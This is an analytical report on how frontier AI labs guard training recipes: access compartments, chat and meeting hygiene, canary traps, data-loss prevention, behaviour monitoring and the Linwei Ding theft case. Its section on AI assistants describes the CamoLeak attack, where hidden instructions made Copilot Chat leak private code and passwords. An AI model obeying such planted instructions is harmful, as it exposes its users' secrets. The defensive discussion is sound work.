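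In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported tightening access to their systems, largely because their models had become better at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (permissions that are always on). It acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs were still on hold in August while engineers moved them to the new environment.

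Anthropic had begun a similar effort in April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default, and retired some shared internal services. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Both companies singled out shared services and standing access, so these were probably real weaknesses at each. However, Anthropic's statement about standing access covers only weights and customer data, so it is unclear whether fewer people can now read its training code.

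According to its February risk report, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources", and requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. But it puts the threat from "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections for weights. It defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

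Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic shares a good deal internally. When it published a pilot risk report in 2025, it removed some passages as commercially sensitive, but it had made all the redacted text broadly available to its technical employees. The company therefore doesn't apply need-to-know to everything it hides from competitors, although nothing suggests that those passages contained a training recipe.

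### Four roles and six kinds of record

A hypothetical lab has 410 technical accounts. To reconstruct its recipe, a person needs the method, the settings and the data mix. The training code reveals the method, as do the notebooks, because engineers have pasted code into them. The checkpoints reveal part of the method. Job configurations and tracker runs both reveal the settings, but only the pipeline code reveals the data mix.

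The lab first moves the training code and the pipeline code out of the common repository into two closed ones. It then restricts the tracker project and the notebooks for its main training runs to the people who work on those runs.

| Role (accounts) | Training code | Pipeline code | Job settings | Tracker runs | Checkpoints | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers (30) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
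| Data engineers (60) | Until change 1 | Yes | No | Until change 2 | No | Until change 2 |
| Product engineers (300) | Until change 1 | Until change 1 | No | Until change 2 | No | No |
| Administrators (20) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the start, anyone with one of the 410 accounts can reconstruct the recipe. Product engineers can't see the job settings, but they can find the same numbers in the tracker.

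The new repositories reduce the count to 110. They shut out the product engineers but not the data engineers. The data engineers still have the pipeline code, can read the settings in the tracker and can find the method in the notebooks. Someone who checked only the repository permissions would think the data engineers had lost access to the method. The second change removes these other routes to the method and reduces the count to 50.

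At the 0.5 percent leak rate assumed earlier, the chance of losing the whole recipe within a year would fall from 87 percent to 22 percent. This estimate treats everyone who can open the records as having read and understood them all, so it overstates the risk from people who never read them.

Restricting only the tracker and notebooks would also have left 50 accounts able to see everything, because no one else could see the settings. But 360 people would still have had the method and the data mix, and a competent rival could find workable settings by experiment. A count of accounts that can see everything should therefore be reported alongside a count of those that can see nearly everything.

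Of the 50 remaining accounts, 20 belong to administrators, who keep the systems running and have little need for the recipe. Giving the administrators just-in-time access would leave only the 30 training engineers with permanent access. The lab would also have to stop administrators from approving their own requests, since they probably run the system that grants access.

The number of people with full access can be higher than the number of accounts that have it. If a service account reads all six kinds of record to update a dashboard, and 25 product engineers know its key, the lab has 51 accounts with full access but 75 people who can use them.

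### AI assistants with wide access

An internal AI assistant could undo both changes. If it can read every repository and answers questions from anyone, all 410 people can get the recipe again by asking for it. A product engineer who means no harm might ask why a model is slow on long documents and get an accurate explanation that includes a secret training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the assistant as an intermediary with broader permissions than any single user, and say that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this.

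The usual remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. When Dr. Chen asks a question, the assistant searches only the files she could open herself, so ALPINE's files never reach the model. The software that retrieves the files has to enforce these permissions. Giving the model access to every file and instructing it not to reveal restricted information is much weaker, because users may find prompts that get around the instruction.

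This works when the assistant looks up files to answer each question, but not if the lab has trained the assistant on its code, because the model may then reproduce a technique without opening any file. The lab then has to leave restricted material out of the training data or limit the assistant to people cleared for everything it was trained on. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already call for a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights, and for keeping such a model within the same security boundary as those insights.

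Giving an AI assistant the same permissions as its user also doesn't protect the user from an attacker. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, called CamoLeak, that used hidden instructions to make the assistant leak code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. The victim was entitled to see everything that leaked. To prevent this, a lab has to limit where the assistant can send information as well as what it can read.

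Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say whose permissions should apply. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. An agent that works overnight for a team of eight could use a service account that can read whatever any of them can read, but this would be the kind of shared account that Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to cut back on. It is safer to give the agent only the permissions that all eight people share. The same applies when one of them asks it a question in a group chat, because everyone in the chat will see the answer.

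## Controlling documents, chat and conversation

An engineer who can't open the training code can often read someone's explanation of it. For example, a lab might train on short documents first and long ones later. In the repository, that technique might be one line among tens of thousands, and an intruder would have to work out that the line matters. A chat message like "sorting by length saved 40 percent, reversing the order did nothing" would reveal the method, the result and a failed experiment.

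People also write messages faster than code and with less supervision. OpenAI required more than one person to approve changes to its infrastructure code, but nobody approves a chat message. Once someone posts it, the software sends it to every member's laptop and phone and adds it to the search index. A message in a channel of 40 people can exist in 80 copies before the writer reconsiders it. The chat company has a copy too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list Slack, GitHub and Notion among the outside vendors that handle this kind of material. They also warn about drafts of conference talks, paper submissions and grant applications, in which researchers explain their methods as clearly as they can.

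Speech leaves fewer copies than writing but no access log, so a lab can't look up who overheard a conversation in the kitchen the way it can look up who opened a file.

### The breach of OpenAI's discussion forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technologies from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with it, and The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

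According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), OpenAI's executives told the board about the theft from an internal forum, and told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private individual who did not work for another country, so they saw no danger to national security. OpenAI did not report the theft to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

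Neither reason is very convincing. Checking whether customer data was taken is a good way to decide whether to warn customers, but it ignores the loss of research secrets. And if a lone hacker could read the forum, a criminal gang or an intelligence service probably could have too. A private individual can also sell what he finds.

The news made some employees worry that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to prevent this. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated.

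OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Matt Knight, the head of security, said OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The company had also recently set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. In the replies The Star printed, neither Bourgeois nor Knight explained what the forum contained or why OpenAI did not tell the police about the theft.

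ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says the theft is not believed to have exposed any algorithms, training data or results, but gives no source. The claim is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, unless "algorithms" means only the code. A written description of a design may be all a competent rival needs. Nobody has published which discussions the hacker read, so the hacker could have learned a valuable method or only seen people talk about one.

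OpenAI's development systems apparently were not breached, but employees had already discussed some of the design details outside those systems, on the forum.

### Labels, closed channels and old messages

Sensitivity labels work best on documents, which have an author and an obvious place to put the label. But the author has to choose the label, and the higher one feels safer. If two-thirds of a lab's documents end up as "highly restricted", the label no longer helps anyone decide which ones need special care. Chat messages are too short and too numerous to label one by one, so labs have to apply any restrictions to the whole channel.

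A closed channel can have the same member list as a compartment, but its history is a weak point. Someone added to answer one question may be able to read everything posted since the channel opened, so it is safer to ask them elsewhere. Members also take material out of the channel, usually for convenience, as when they continue a discussion in private messages or paste a chart into a bigger channel to settle an argument. Software that scans messages can catch some of this.

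Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies at ISL2 and above to forbid staff from sending sensitive insights by text message, personal email or any messaging app the company doesn't manage. At ISL4, the ban explicitly covers end-to-end encrypted apps. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the message still ends up on a phone outside the company's control. The ban depends on the approved system being convenient. If joining a closed channel takes two days, staff who need to fix a failing training run will use their phones instead.

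Deleting old messages limits what an intruder can take in one visit. A channel with 50 messages a day accumulates about 55,000 in three years. If the lab deletes messages after 90 days, someone who breaks in for one night finds only 4,500. An intruder who stays for a year can still read nearly 23,000 as new ones arrive. At ISL4, the RAND measures also require working copies of sensitive data to expire after a set time, at the end of a project or when they lose contact with the company's network.

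Researchers have good reason to dislike message expiry, because old discussions are often the only record of why an experiment failed. Many will copy useful messages into their own notes, which are probably less secure than the channel. A company in a lawsuit may also have to preserve messages it would prefer to delete.

Search needs to apply the same permissions as the channels and documents it covers. It has to leave files the user can't open out of both the results and the result count, because a title alone can reveal a secret. For example, a search for "document length" might return a locked file called "Short-first ordering, final results".

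Correct permissions don't prevent people from combining things they are allowed to read. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, described a harmless example in an April 2026 interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*. An employee can have Claude read everything a manager has posted on Slack in the past week and infer which priorities the manager hasn't mentioned to that employee. The same request about a researcher might reveal what she is testing, even if she has been careful in every post. Before AI assistants, a colleague would have needed many hours to do this.

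### Tracing a leaked copy

At ISL3, the RAND measures include watermarks, as few paper copies as possible, and software that limits screenshots, printing and copying text into unapproved programs. These limits mainly stop careless copying. Anyone can photograph a screen with a phone, and RAND's measures don't keep personal phones out of secure research areas until ISL4. A visible watermark with the reader's name discourages photographs because the picture shows whose copy it was, but it doesn't help if the reader retypes the text.

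A canary trap survives retyping because the mark is in the words. Each recipient gets a slightly different text, and the company records who got which version. Suppose four people receive a memo containing the sentence "The new run used 4,096 chips and finished on Tuesday", with three small variations.

| Recipient | Adjective | Chips | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | new | 4,096 | finished |
| Ben | new | 4,100 | ended |
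| Chloe | latest | 4,096 | ended |
| Dev | latest | 4,100 | finished |

If a newspaper prints "the latest run used 4,096 chips and ended on Tuesday", the text came from Chloe's copy. Two variations would be enough to tell four people apart. The third lets the company identify the copy even if the newspaper leaves out any one of the three details. For a compartment of 30 people, five variations with two options each give 32 versions, and a sixth again allows for one missing detail. If the newspaper prints only two of the original five, about eight people remain under suspicion.

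Recipients can defeat the trap by comparing copies. Ana and Ben would see that theirs differ in the number and the verb, and could leak a version with Ana's number and Ben's verb. Nobody in the table received that version, so the company would learn only that someone had altered the text. If the memo had gone to eight people, each with a different one of the eight possible versions, the mixed version would match an innocent colleague's copy.

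Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked. Chloe may have left the memo on a printer, or someone may have taken over her account, so it would be unfair to fire her on this evidence alone.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting canaries in training recipes and parameter settings as well as in internal documentation. Altering a setting is riskier than varying an adjective, because an engineer might use the altered setting in a real training run. The variations should therefore be too small to matter or in details that nobody acts on. The method also doesn't suit group chat, where everyone reads the same message.

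The bigger limitation of a canary trap is that the company has to see the leaked text. Journalists often publish memos, sometimes word for word, but a rival would use a stolen recipe quietly. The trap is therefore a good way to find an employee who talks to the press but is unlikely to catch a spy.

### Screens, meetings and talks

In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, friendly hackers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. RAND's measures against this are mostly cheap. At ISL3, staff lock away printouts and notebooks, keep sensitive material off whiteboards, and work where nobody can see their screens through a window. At ISL4, the company adds filters that make screens hard to read from the side. These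 protections depend on people working in the office, and a researcher who opens a loss curve on a plane has at most the screen filter.

A meeting, like a folder, needs a list of permitted people, and the organizer should check that everyone in the room and on the video call is on it. OpenAI reportedly had a similar rule for casual office conversation about Strawberry. Such a rule is hard to follow at a crowded lunch table, where a speaker may not know who else is cleared and can't ask without mentioning the project.

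Transcription turns conversation into a searchable document. Avasare told Lenny's Newsletter that he has Claude review transcripts of his team's discussions and suggest feedback for the people who report to him. If a meeting covers a secret method, the organizer should give the transcript the same access list as the meeting or turn transcription off, so that people outside that list can't search what was said.

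Stronger attackers can listen to a meeting without attending it. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of chips, that vibrated slightly as people talked nearby. At ISL4, the most sensitive discussions therefore take place in soundproof rooms. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such measures. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against states. Soundproofing wouldn't stop a recorder inside the room, like the one that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in an executive conference room.

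Conferences are harder to control than offices because researchers go there to talk about their work. An intelligence officer can pose as an interested colleague and question a researcher over dinner, who may not realize that a detail is secret. From ISL4, the RAND measures require review of papers, blog posts and other public communications that might touch on sensitive insights. A reviewer can remove a slide before a talk, but can't review the speaker's answers to questions afterwards. Declining to answer can also reveal information. If a speaker says "no, we don't use that" about one technique and "I can't comment" about the next, the audience learns something about both. It is better to refuse all questions about training methods, even those that seem harmless.

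At ISL5, staff may not discuss protected insights outside approved secure areas, even in private. No company can check what its researchers say to their partners at home, so this rule relies almost entirely on trust.

### How staff describe OpenAI and Anthropic

*Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes the experience of an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later. He wrote that everything ran on Slack and that he received perhaps ten emails while there. He called OpenAI very secretive and said it had a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, though he may have meant only people outside the company. He also regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff.

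Separate workspaces are a stronger barrier than closed channels in one workspace, because outsiders can't join them by accident. But with only a handful of workspaces for 3,000 employees, each one is large. If most of the research staff shared one, a hacker who got into it would find much the same kind of material as the hacker did in 2023.

Anthropic also uses Slack, and by Avasare's account it does so very openly. Employees have "notebook" channels, which work like personal Twitter feeds, and he said that anyone can join the notebooks of people in research and learn whatever they want. Staff argue with Dario Amodei in his channel. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that he speaks to the whole company, 2,500 people at the time, for an hour every two weeks about its models, its products and the outside world, and then takes questions. He said that with a company of people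 you trust, you can be "entirely unfiltered".

This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the strict need-to-know rule that Amodei described in 2023. Anthropic may be open about strategy and general research while keeping individual compute multipliers in closed channels. Avasare works on growth and might not know that such channels exist. If so, the notebooks are a likely place for someone to reveal a secret by accident. A researcher who writes that her runs suddenly needed much less compute would alert hundreds of colleagues that there is something to ask about.

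Openness has also caused Anthropic trouble outside research. In late February 2026, Amodei wrote a long post to staff about the company's dispute with the US Department of War, and it leaked within a week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the post jeopardized negotiations. Amodei apologized for its tone, called it out of date, and said that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to. On March 4, the same week as the leak, Anthropic received a letter from the department confirming that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

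But such leaks seem to be rare. Heath (2026), a journalist, wrote that Amodei's long notes to employees "almost never leak" and found only two cases, this one and a note from the summer of 2025 about courting investors in the Middle East. The contrast with OpenAI is only suggestive because the OpenAI engineer was describing company news of all kinds, and OpenAI attracts more press attention.

Heath's count can be roughly compared with the leak rate of 0.5 percent a year assumed earlier. Anthropic grew from about 300 employees in late 2023 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in February 2026, for a total of between 2,000 and 3,000 person-years. Two leaks in that time would mean a rate of 0.1 percent a year or slightly less. This estimate excludes leaks to rivals that never became public, and employees may treat a note about strategy differently from a training method. Even at this low rate, a company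 of 2,500 people should expect about two of its chief executive's notes to reach the press each year.

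## Detecting leaks through data-loss prevention and staff monitoring

A canary trap helps a company only after its leaked text has appeared in the press. Two kinds of software are meant to catch a leak earlier, while an employee is still collecting the material or sending it out. Data-loss prevention (DLP) examines the material itself, and user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) examines what each account and device does, regardless of the content.

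Data-loss prevention and staff monitoring are aimed at people whom access controls let through. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an insider as acting without authorization if she is allowed to read an insight but passes it to someone who isn't. Her access is valid, so the company can catch her only by watching what she does with the file afterwards.

### Where DLP watches

A company can run DLP on employees' devices, on its network and in its cloud storage. On a laptop, the software checks a file when someone copies it to a USB drive, prints it or uploads it through a browser. It reads the file before any encryption, and it works as well at home as in the office. But it covers only machines where the company has installed it, which excludes personal phones.

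A network gateway inspects outgoing traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt each connection, inspect it and encrypt it again. It can cover machines that don't run DLP software, such as training servers, but it misses a laptop on home wifi unless the company routes that laptop's traffic through the gateway.

In cloud storage, the software scans existing files and checks who can open them. It might find a training document that anyone with the link can read. This is a good way to clean up old mistakes, although the file may already have been exposed for months.

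### How DLP recognizes a secret

Labels are the easiest thing for data-loss prevention software to check, but software that relies on them will miss unlabeled files and may miss text pasted into a new document.

Patterns describe what sensitive text looks like. A bank can search for 16-digit numbers that pass the arithmetic check built into card numbers, which most random numbers fail. Descriptions of training methods have no standard format. A lab can search for codenames, or for the names of hyperparameters next to numbers, but the hyperparameter search will also match public tutorials and open-source programs that its engineers share every day.

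A fingerprint is a short number that a program computes from a file, so that identical files give the same number. The simplest kind covers the whole file and changes completely if someone edits one character. To recognize extracts, the software instead fingerprints overlapping runs of words. With runs of eight words, a 1,000-word memo has 993 fingerprints. If someone pastes 100 words of it into an email, all 93 runs in the extract match. Changing one word in the middle of the extract breaks eight of those matches and leaves 85, still enough for an alert. If someone explains the same idea in their own words, there may be no matches.

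The company has to fingerprint a document before the software can recognize it, so fingerprinting suits a finished training recipe better than a newly written note.

A language model could recognize a paraphrased secret, but someone would first have to give it a description of that secret. The scanner would then contain descriptions of all the methods it was meant to protect, and the people who maintain it would become integrators with access to all of them.

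When the software finds a match, it can log the transfer, warn the user or block it. Logging disrupts nobody, but it achieves little unless someone reads the log. A warning might ask Dr. Chen to confirm that she means to send an ALPINE summary outside the company, and to type a reason. This stops honest mistakes, but a dishonest employee will make up a reason. Blocking stops both mistakes and deliberate leaks, but it stops legitimate work when the match is wrong. It makes sense to block transfers that almost never have a good reason, such as sending a labeled recipe to a personal account, and to log or warn about the rest.

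### Flagging unusual behavior

UEBA starts by collecting records of logins, badge scans, downloads and opened files. It links the ones that belong to the same person, who may have several accounts and devices. (The "entities" in the name are things like servers, laptops and service accounts, which can also start behaving oddly if an intruder takes them over.)

The software then calculates what is normal for each employee. Suppose an engineer opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 90 files is five standard deviations above her average. She may just be debugging, so the software also checks for other signs, such as a repository she has never used, a login at 3 a.m. or an upload to a personal account. It also compares her with colleagues in the same job. If the whole team opened 90 files that day, there is probably a deadline. If her combined score passes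 a threshold, an investigator gets an alert.

Some checks don't require a history of an employee's past activity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of former engineer Linwei Ding describes one at Google. If an employee's account connects from one place while their badge opens a door somewhere else, the system generates an "Impossible Location Signal" and notifies the security team.

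Researchers' past activity is a poor baseline for detecting leaks. Someone who moves to a new project opens dozens of unfamiliar files, just as a thief would. A new employee has no past activity to compare against, and if someone has leaked since her first month, leaking will look normal for her. Copying an entire repository may also go unnoticed if an engineer's AI agent already reads 4,000 files a night under her account, so a lab should record what agents do separately from what their users do.

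### Thirty false alarms for three leakers

Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* describes OpenAI as a company of 3,000 people. Suppose a lab of that size has three leakers, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the software would flag about 30 innocent employees and about three leakers.

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, three of whom are leaking information, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of leakers and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the software will flag 2.7 leakers and about 30 innocent employees, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real. This happens even when the software works as intended, because leakers are so rare that a small error rate among other employees produces far more false alarms than real ones.

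Even if the software caught all three leakers, the share of real alarms would rise only from 8 to 9 percent. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the software would have to flag no more than about one innocent employee in 1,100.

The workload depends on how often the software checks each employee. If the 1 percent applies to one review a year, investigators have 30 innocent people to clear. If it applies to every working day, they have about 7,500 false alarms a year. At four hours each, clearing them would take 15 full-time investigators. A smaller team would probably start closing alerts unread, or raise the threshold until the software missed most leakers too.

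A flagged person is more likely to be a leaker when leakers are more common in the group being checked. In the table, the error rates stay the same and only the group changes. The numbers of leakers are assumptions.

| Group | People | Leakers | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 3 | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| All staff, if 0.5% are leaking | 3,000 | 15 | 13.5 | 30 | 31% |
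| Staff who have just resigned | 300 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 38% |
| Staff who opened a document that later leaked | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 76% |

An alarm about an ordinary employee justifies only a look at the records. Investigators should start with checks she won't notice, such as whether she had a support ticket for the transfer or changed teams that week, because questioning all 33 people would insult the 30 who are innocent and warn the other three.

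A second test can help if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would clear nearly all of the 30 innocent people and still flag 2.4 of the leakers. But two tests often go wrong for the same reason. A researcher who has just joined a new project will open unfamiliar files and download a lot of them, so she may fail both.

### What neither tool can see

Neither kind of software can detect an idea that an employee remembers and uses in her next job, explains over dinner, or types in other words on her own computer. The experts RAND consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone can't deal with employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation.

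A 90 percent detection rate applies only to leaks that pass through a monitored system. If half of all leaks happen in conversation, the overall detection rate is 45 percent, and the conversational leaks will not appear in the company's alert records.

Monitoring works best for large secrets, such as a codebase, and worst for a trick that can be explained in a sentence. The public cases mostly involve large secrets because prosecutors and company lawyers need evidence, and copied files leave plenty of it, while a remembered idea leaves almost none. These cases therefore don't show how most training methods leak.

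### Linwei Ding's uploads

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centers, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

According to the superseding indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier *Indictment* (2024) had alleged more than 500. By the time of the trial, prosecutors described the stolen trade secrets as more than 2,000 pages.

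Google already had most of the defenses described above. Its DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers, and the company recorded uploads to cloud drives. Software and human analysts regularly reviewed badge scans, logins and network addresses. Google had also applied a form of need-to-know by restricting these secrets to employees whose jobs related to them, but Ding was one of those employees. Prosecutors had a reason to present these defenses favorably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

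Ding changed the form of the material before he uploaded it, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The pace may also have helped, because a thousand files in 346 days is about three a day, and an engineer might easily move that many for ordinary reasons.

| Date | Ding | Google |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Began uploading files | Recorded the activity but did not discover the theft |
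| June 2022 | Received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup | Did not know |
| May 2023 | Stopped the first series of uploads; had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, by May 30 | Did not know |
| November 24, 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Did not know |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files from China, to a second personal account | Detected the upload and had questioned him by December 8 |
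| December 8, 2023 | Signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Did not yet know about the earlier uploads |
| December 26, 2023 | Resigned, effective January 5 | Received his resignation |
| December 29, 2023 | Still employed | Learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access, searched his history and found the earlier uploads |

Google caught the last upload within six days, but it didn't discover the others until 19 months after the first. The evidence had been in Google's own records throughout, but Google searched for it only after learning that one of its engineers had appeared at a conference as another company's chief executive.

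By December 8, Ding had admitted to putting company files in a personal account. Google had his network history, but by the prosecutors' account it searched that history only three weeks later, after it heard about the pitch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Those dates put the download after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything. A full search on December 8 might have prevented the download. Once an alert turns out to be real, investigators should go through the person's whole record, since the base-rate problem no longer applies.

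Google's location check may have failed as well. On three days in early December, a colleague helped make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China. If he connected to Google's network from China on any of those days, the check should have flagged the mismatch. Prosecutors don't mention an alert, and they say Google discovered the deception by reviewing camera footage around December 29.

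Google's security staff retrieved his work laptop on January 4, 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

### How the case ended

A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported on January 29. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, had argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

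In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial but postponed a decision on one element of the espionage counts, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. In August, Chhabria threw out those counts but let the seven theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

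On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports put the fine at either $25,000 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026) or $2,500 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

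The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry a company more than a brilliant operation would, because Ding still kept it up for almost a year. The case is less informative about leaks of training methods. Ding took thousands of pages of designs for chips and the software that coordinates them, and that much material has to leave as files. If his secret had been the order in which to feed documents to a model, he would have had nothing to upload.

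### Employees who are about to leave

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer in federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok in July, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also alleged that he admitted at a meeting in August to taking files and trying to hide it. The company's account of its own security deserves the same caution as the prosecutors' account of Google's.

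Both cases involve people who were leaving, which suggests a simple improvement: a company could review several months of transfers whenever someone resigns, rather than wait for an alert. In the table above, the share of alarms that are real rises from 8 percent for all staff to 38 percent for people who have just resigned, if two of the three leakers are among them. The review would have to go back a long way, because a check of Ding's last 90 days would have missed his entire first series of uploads, which ended almost eight months before he resigned.

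This kind of review happens after the copying, but it may still be early enough to recover the files before a rival uses them. A rival that hires the employee has good reason to cooperate if it would otherwise face a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's insider-risk team and its leak-tracing tool

OpenAI has had an insider-risk team to protect its proprietary data from its own staff, and it reorganized that team in 2025. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which retells The Information's original story, reports that OpenAI confirmed letting some members go.

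Wccftech uses both "laid off", which fits a reorganization, and "fired", which would suggest that the people guarding the secrets had done something wrong. Its retelling mentions no misconduct, which slightly favors a layoff. OpenAI was also reportedly tightening its other internal security that year. It may have handed the team's work to other staff or to software, or it may have had fewer people doing it.

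Early in 2026, Palazzolo reported in *Source*, published by The Information, that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The claim comes from one unnamed person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

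Finding the source of a known leak is easier than watching all 3,000 employees for signs of one, because the company already knows roughly what got out. Suppose 30 people opened the document behind a news story and one of them leaked it. If monitoring software with the error rates used earlier flagged one of the 30, it would be right about three times in four.

The Decoder refers to people who had access, while Palazzolo refers to access logs, and this difference affects how well the method works. If 800 people could open a channel and only 40 did so that week, a list based on permissions is 20 times as long as one based on logs. The shorter list is more useful but also more likely to leave out the leaker, who may have heard the news from one of the 40.

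Even the logs for a large shared channel may list hundreds of names, so the tool should work best for leaks from small compartments. Because OpenAI staff communicate mainly through Slack, the tool can search much of what they write to each other. But like a canary trap, it needs a published text to work from, so it is unlikely to catch a spy. It also cannot distinguish a careless gossip from an employee who went to the press about a safety problem and who may have legal protection.

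If the tool can read every document, it also weakens compartments, just as any AI assistant with broad permissions does, and OpenAI would have to count the security staff who use it as integrators.

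## Enforcing the rules while keeping safety oversight possible

When a log shows that an employee sent a restricted document outside the company, a manager still has to decide how to respond. Responses range from a reminder to a lawsuit, and the harsher ones affect everyone who hears about them. Safety researchers are the hardest case because talking to outsiders can be part of their job.

### Training, access reviews and warnings

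Enforcement starts with training employees, since it is hard to justify punishing someone for breaking a rule she had never heard of. Borderline cases make the best exercises. Suppose the secret is again that the model trains on short documents first, and halfway through a run a colleague outside the compartment asks why the model is so bad at long ones. Almost any honest answer would reveal something. An employee who has practiced referring such questions to the compartment's owner will handle this better than one who has only seen slides.

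In an access review, a manager confirms every few months that people still need the permissions they have. A manager with 12 people who hold 50 permissions each has 600 entries to check, and will probably approve most of them without thinking. Software can shorten the list to permissions unused for 90 days. But people sometimes use access they no longer need, so the manager should occasionally ask what even a regularly used permission is for.

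Warnings suit careless mistakes, such as pasting a chart into the wrong channel. It makes sense to treat people who report their own mistakes more gently than people who hide them, because the lab often has no other way to find out. If the lab fires the first person who reports a mistake, the next one will keep quiet, and the lab will miss its chance to delete the message before many people read it.

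A dismissed employee loses access to new secrets but still knows the old ones. The company can also no longer monitor her at work, and she may hold a grudge. Dismissal therefore protects secrets mainly through its effect on the people who stay. They can avoid breaking the same rule if they know which one it was, but otherwise they may also stop doing things the rules allow.

### Agreements and exits

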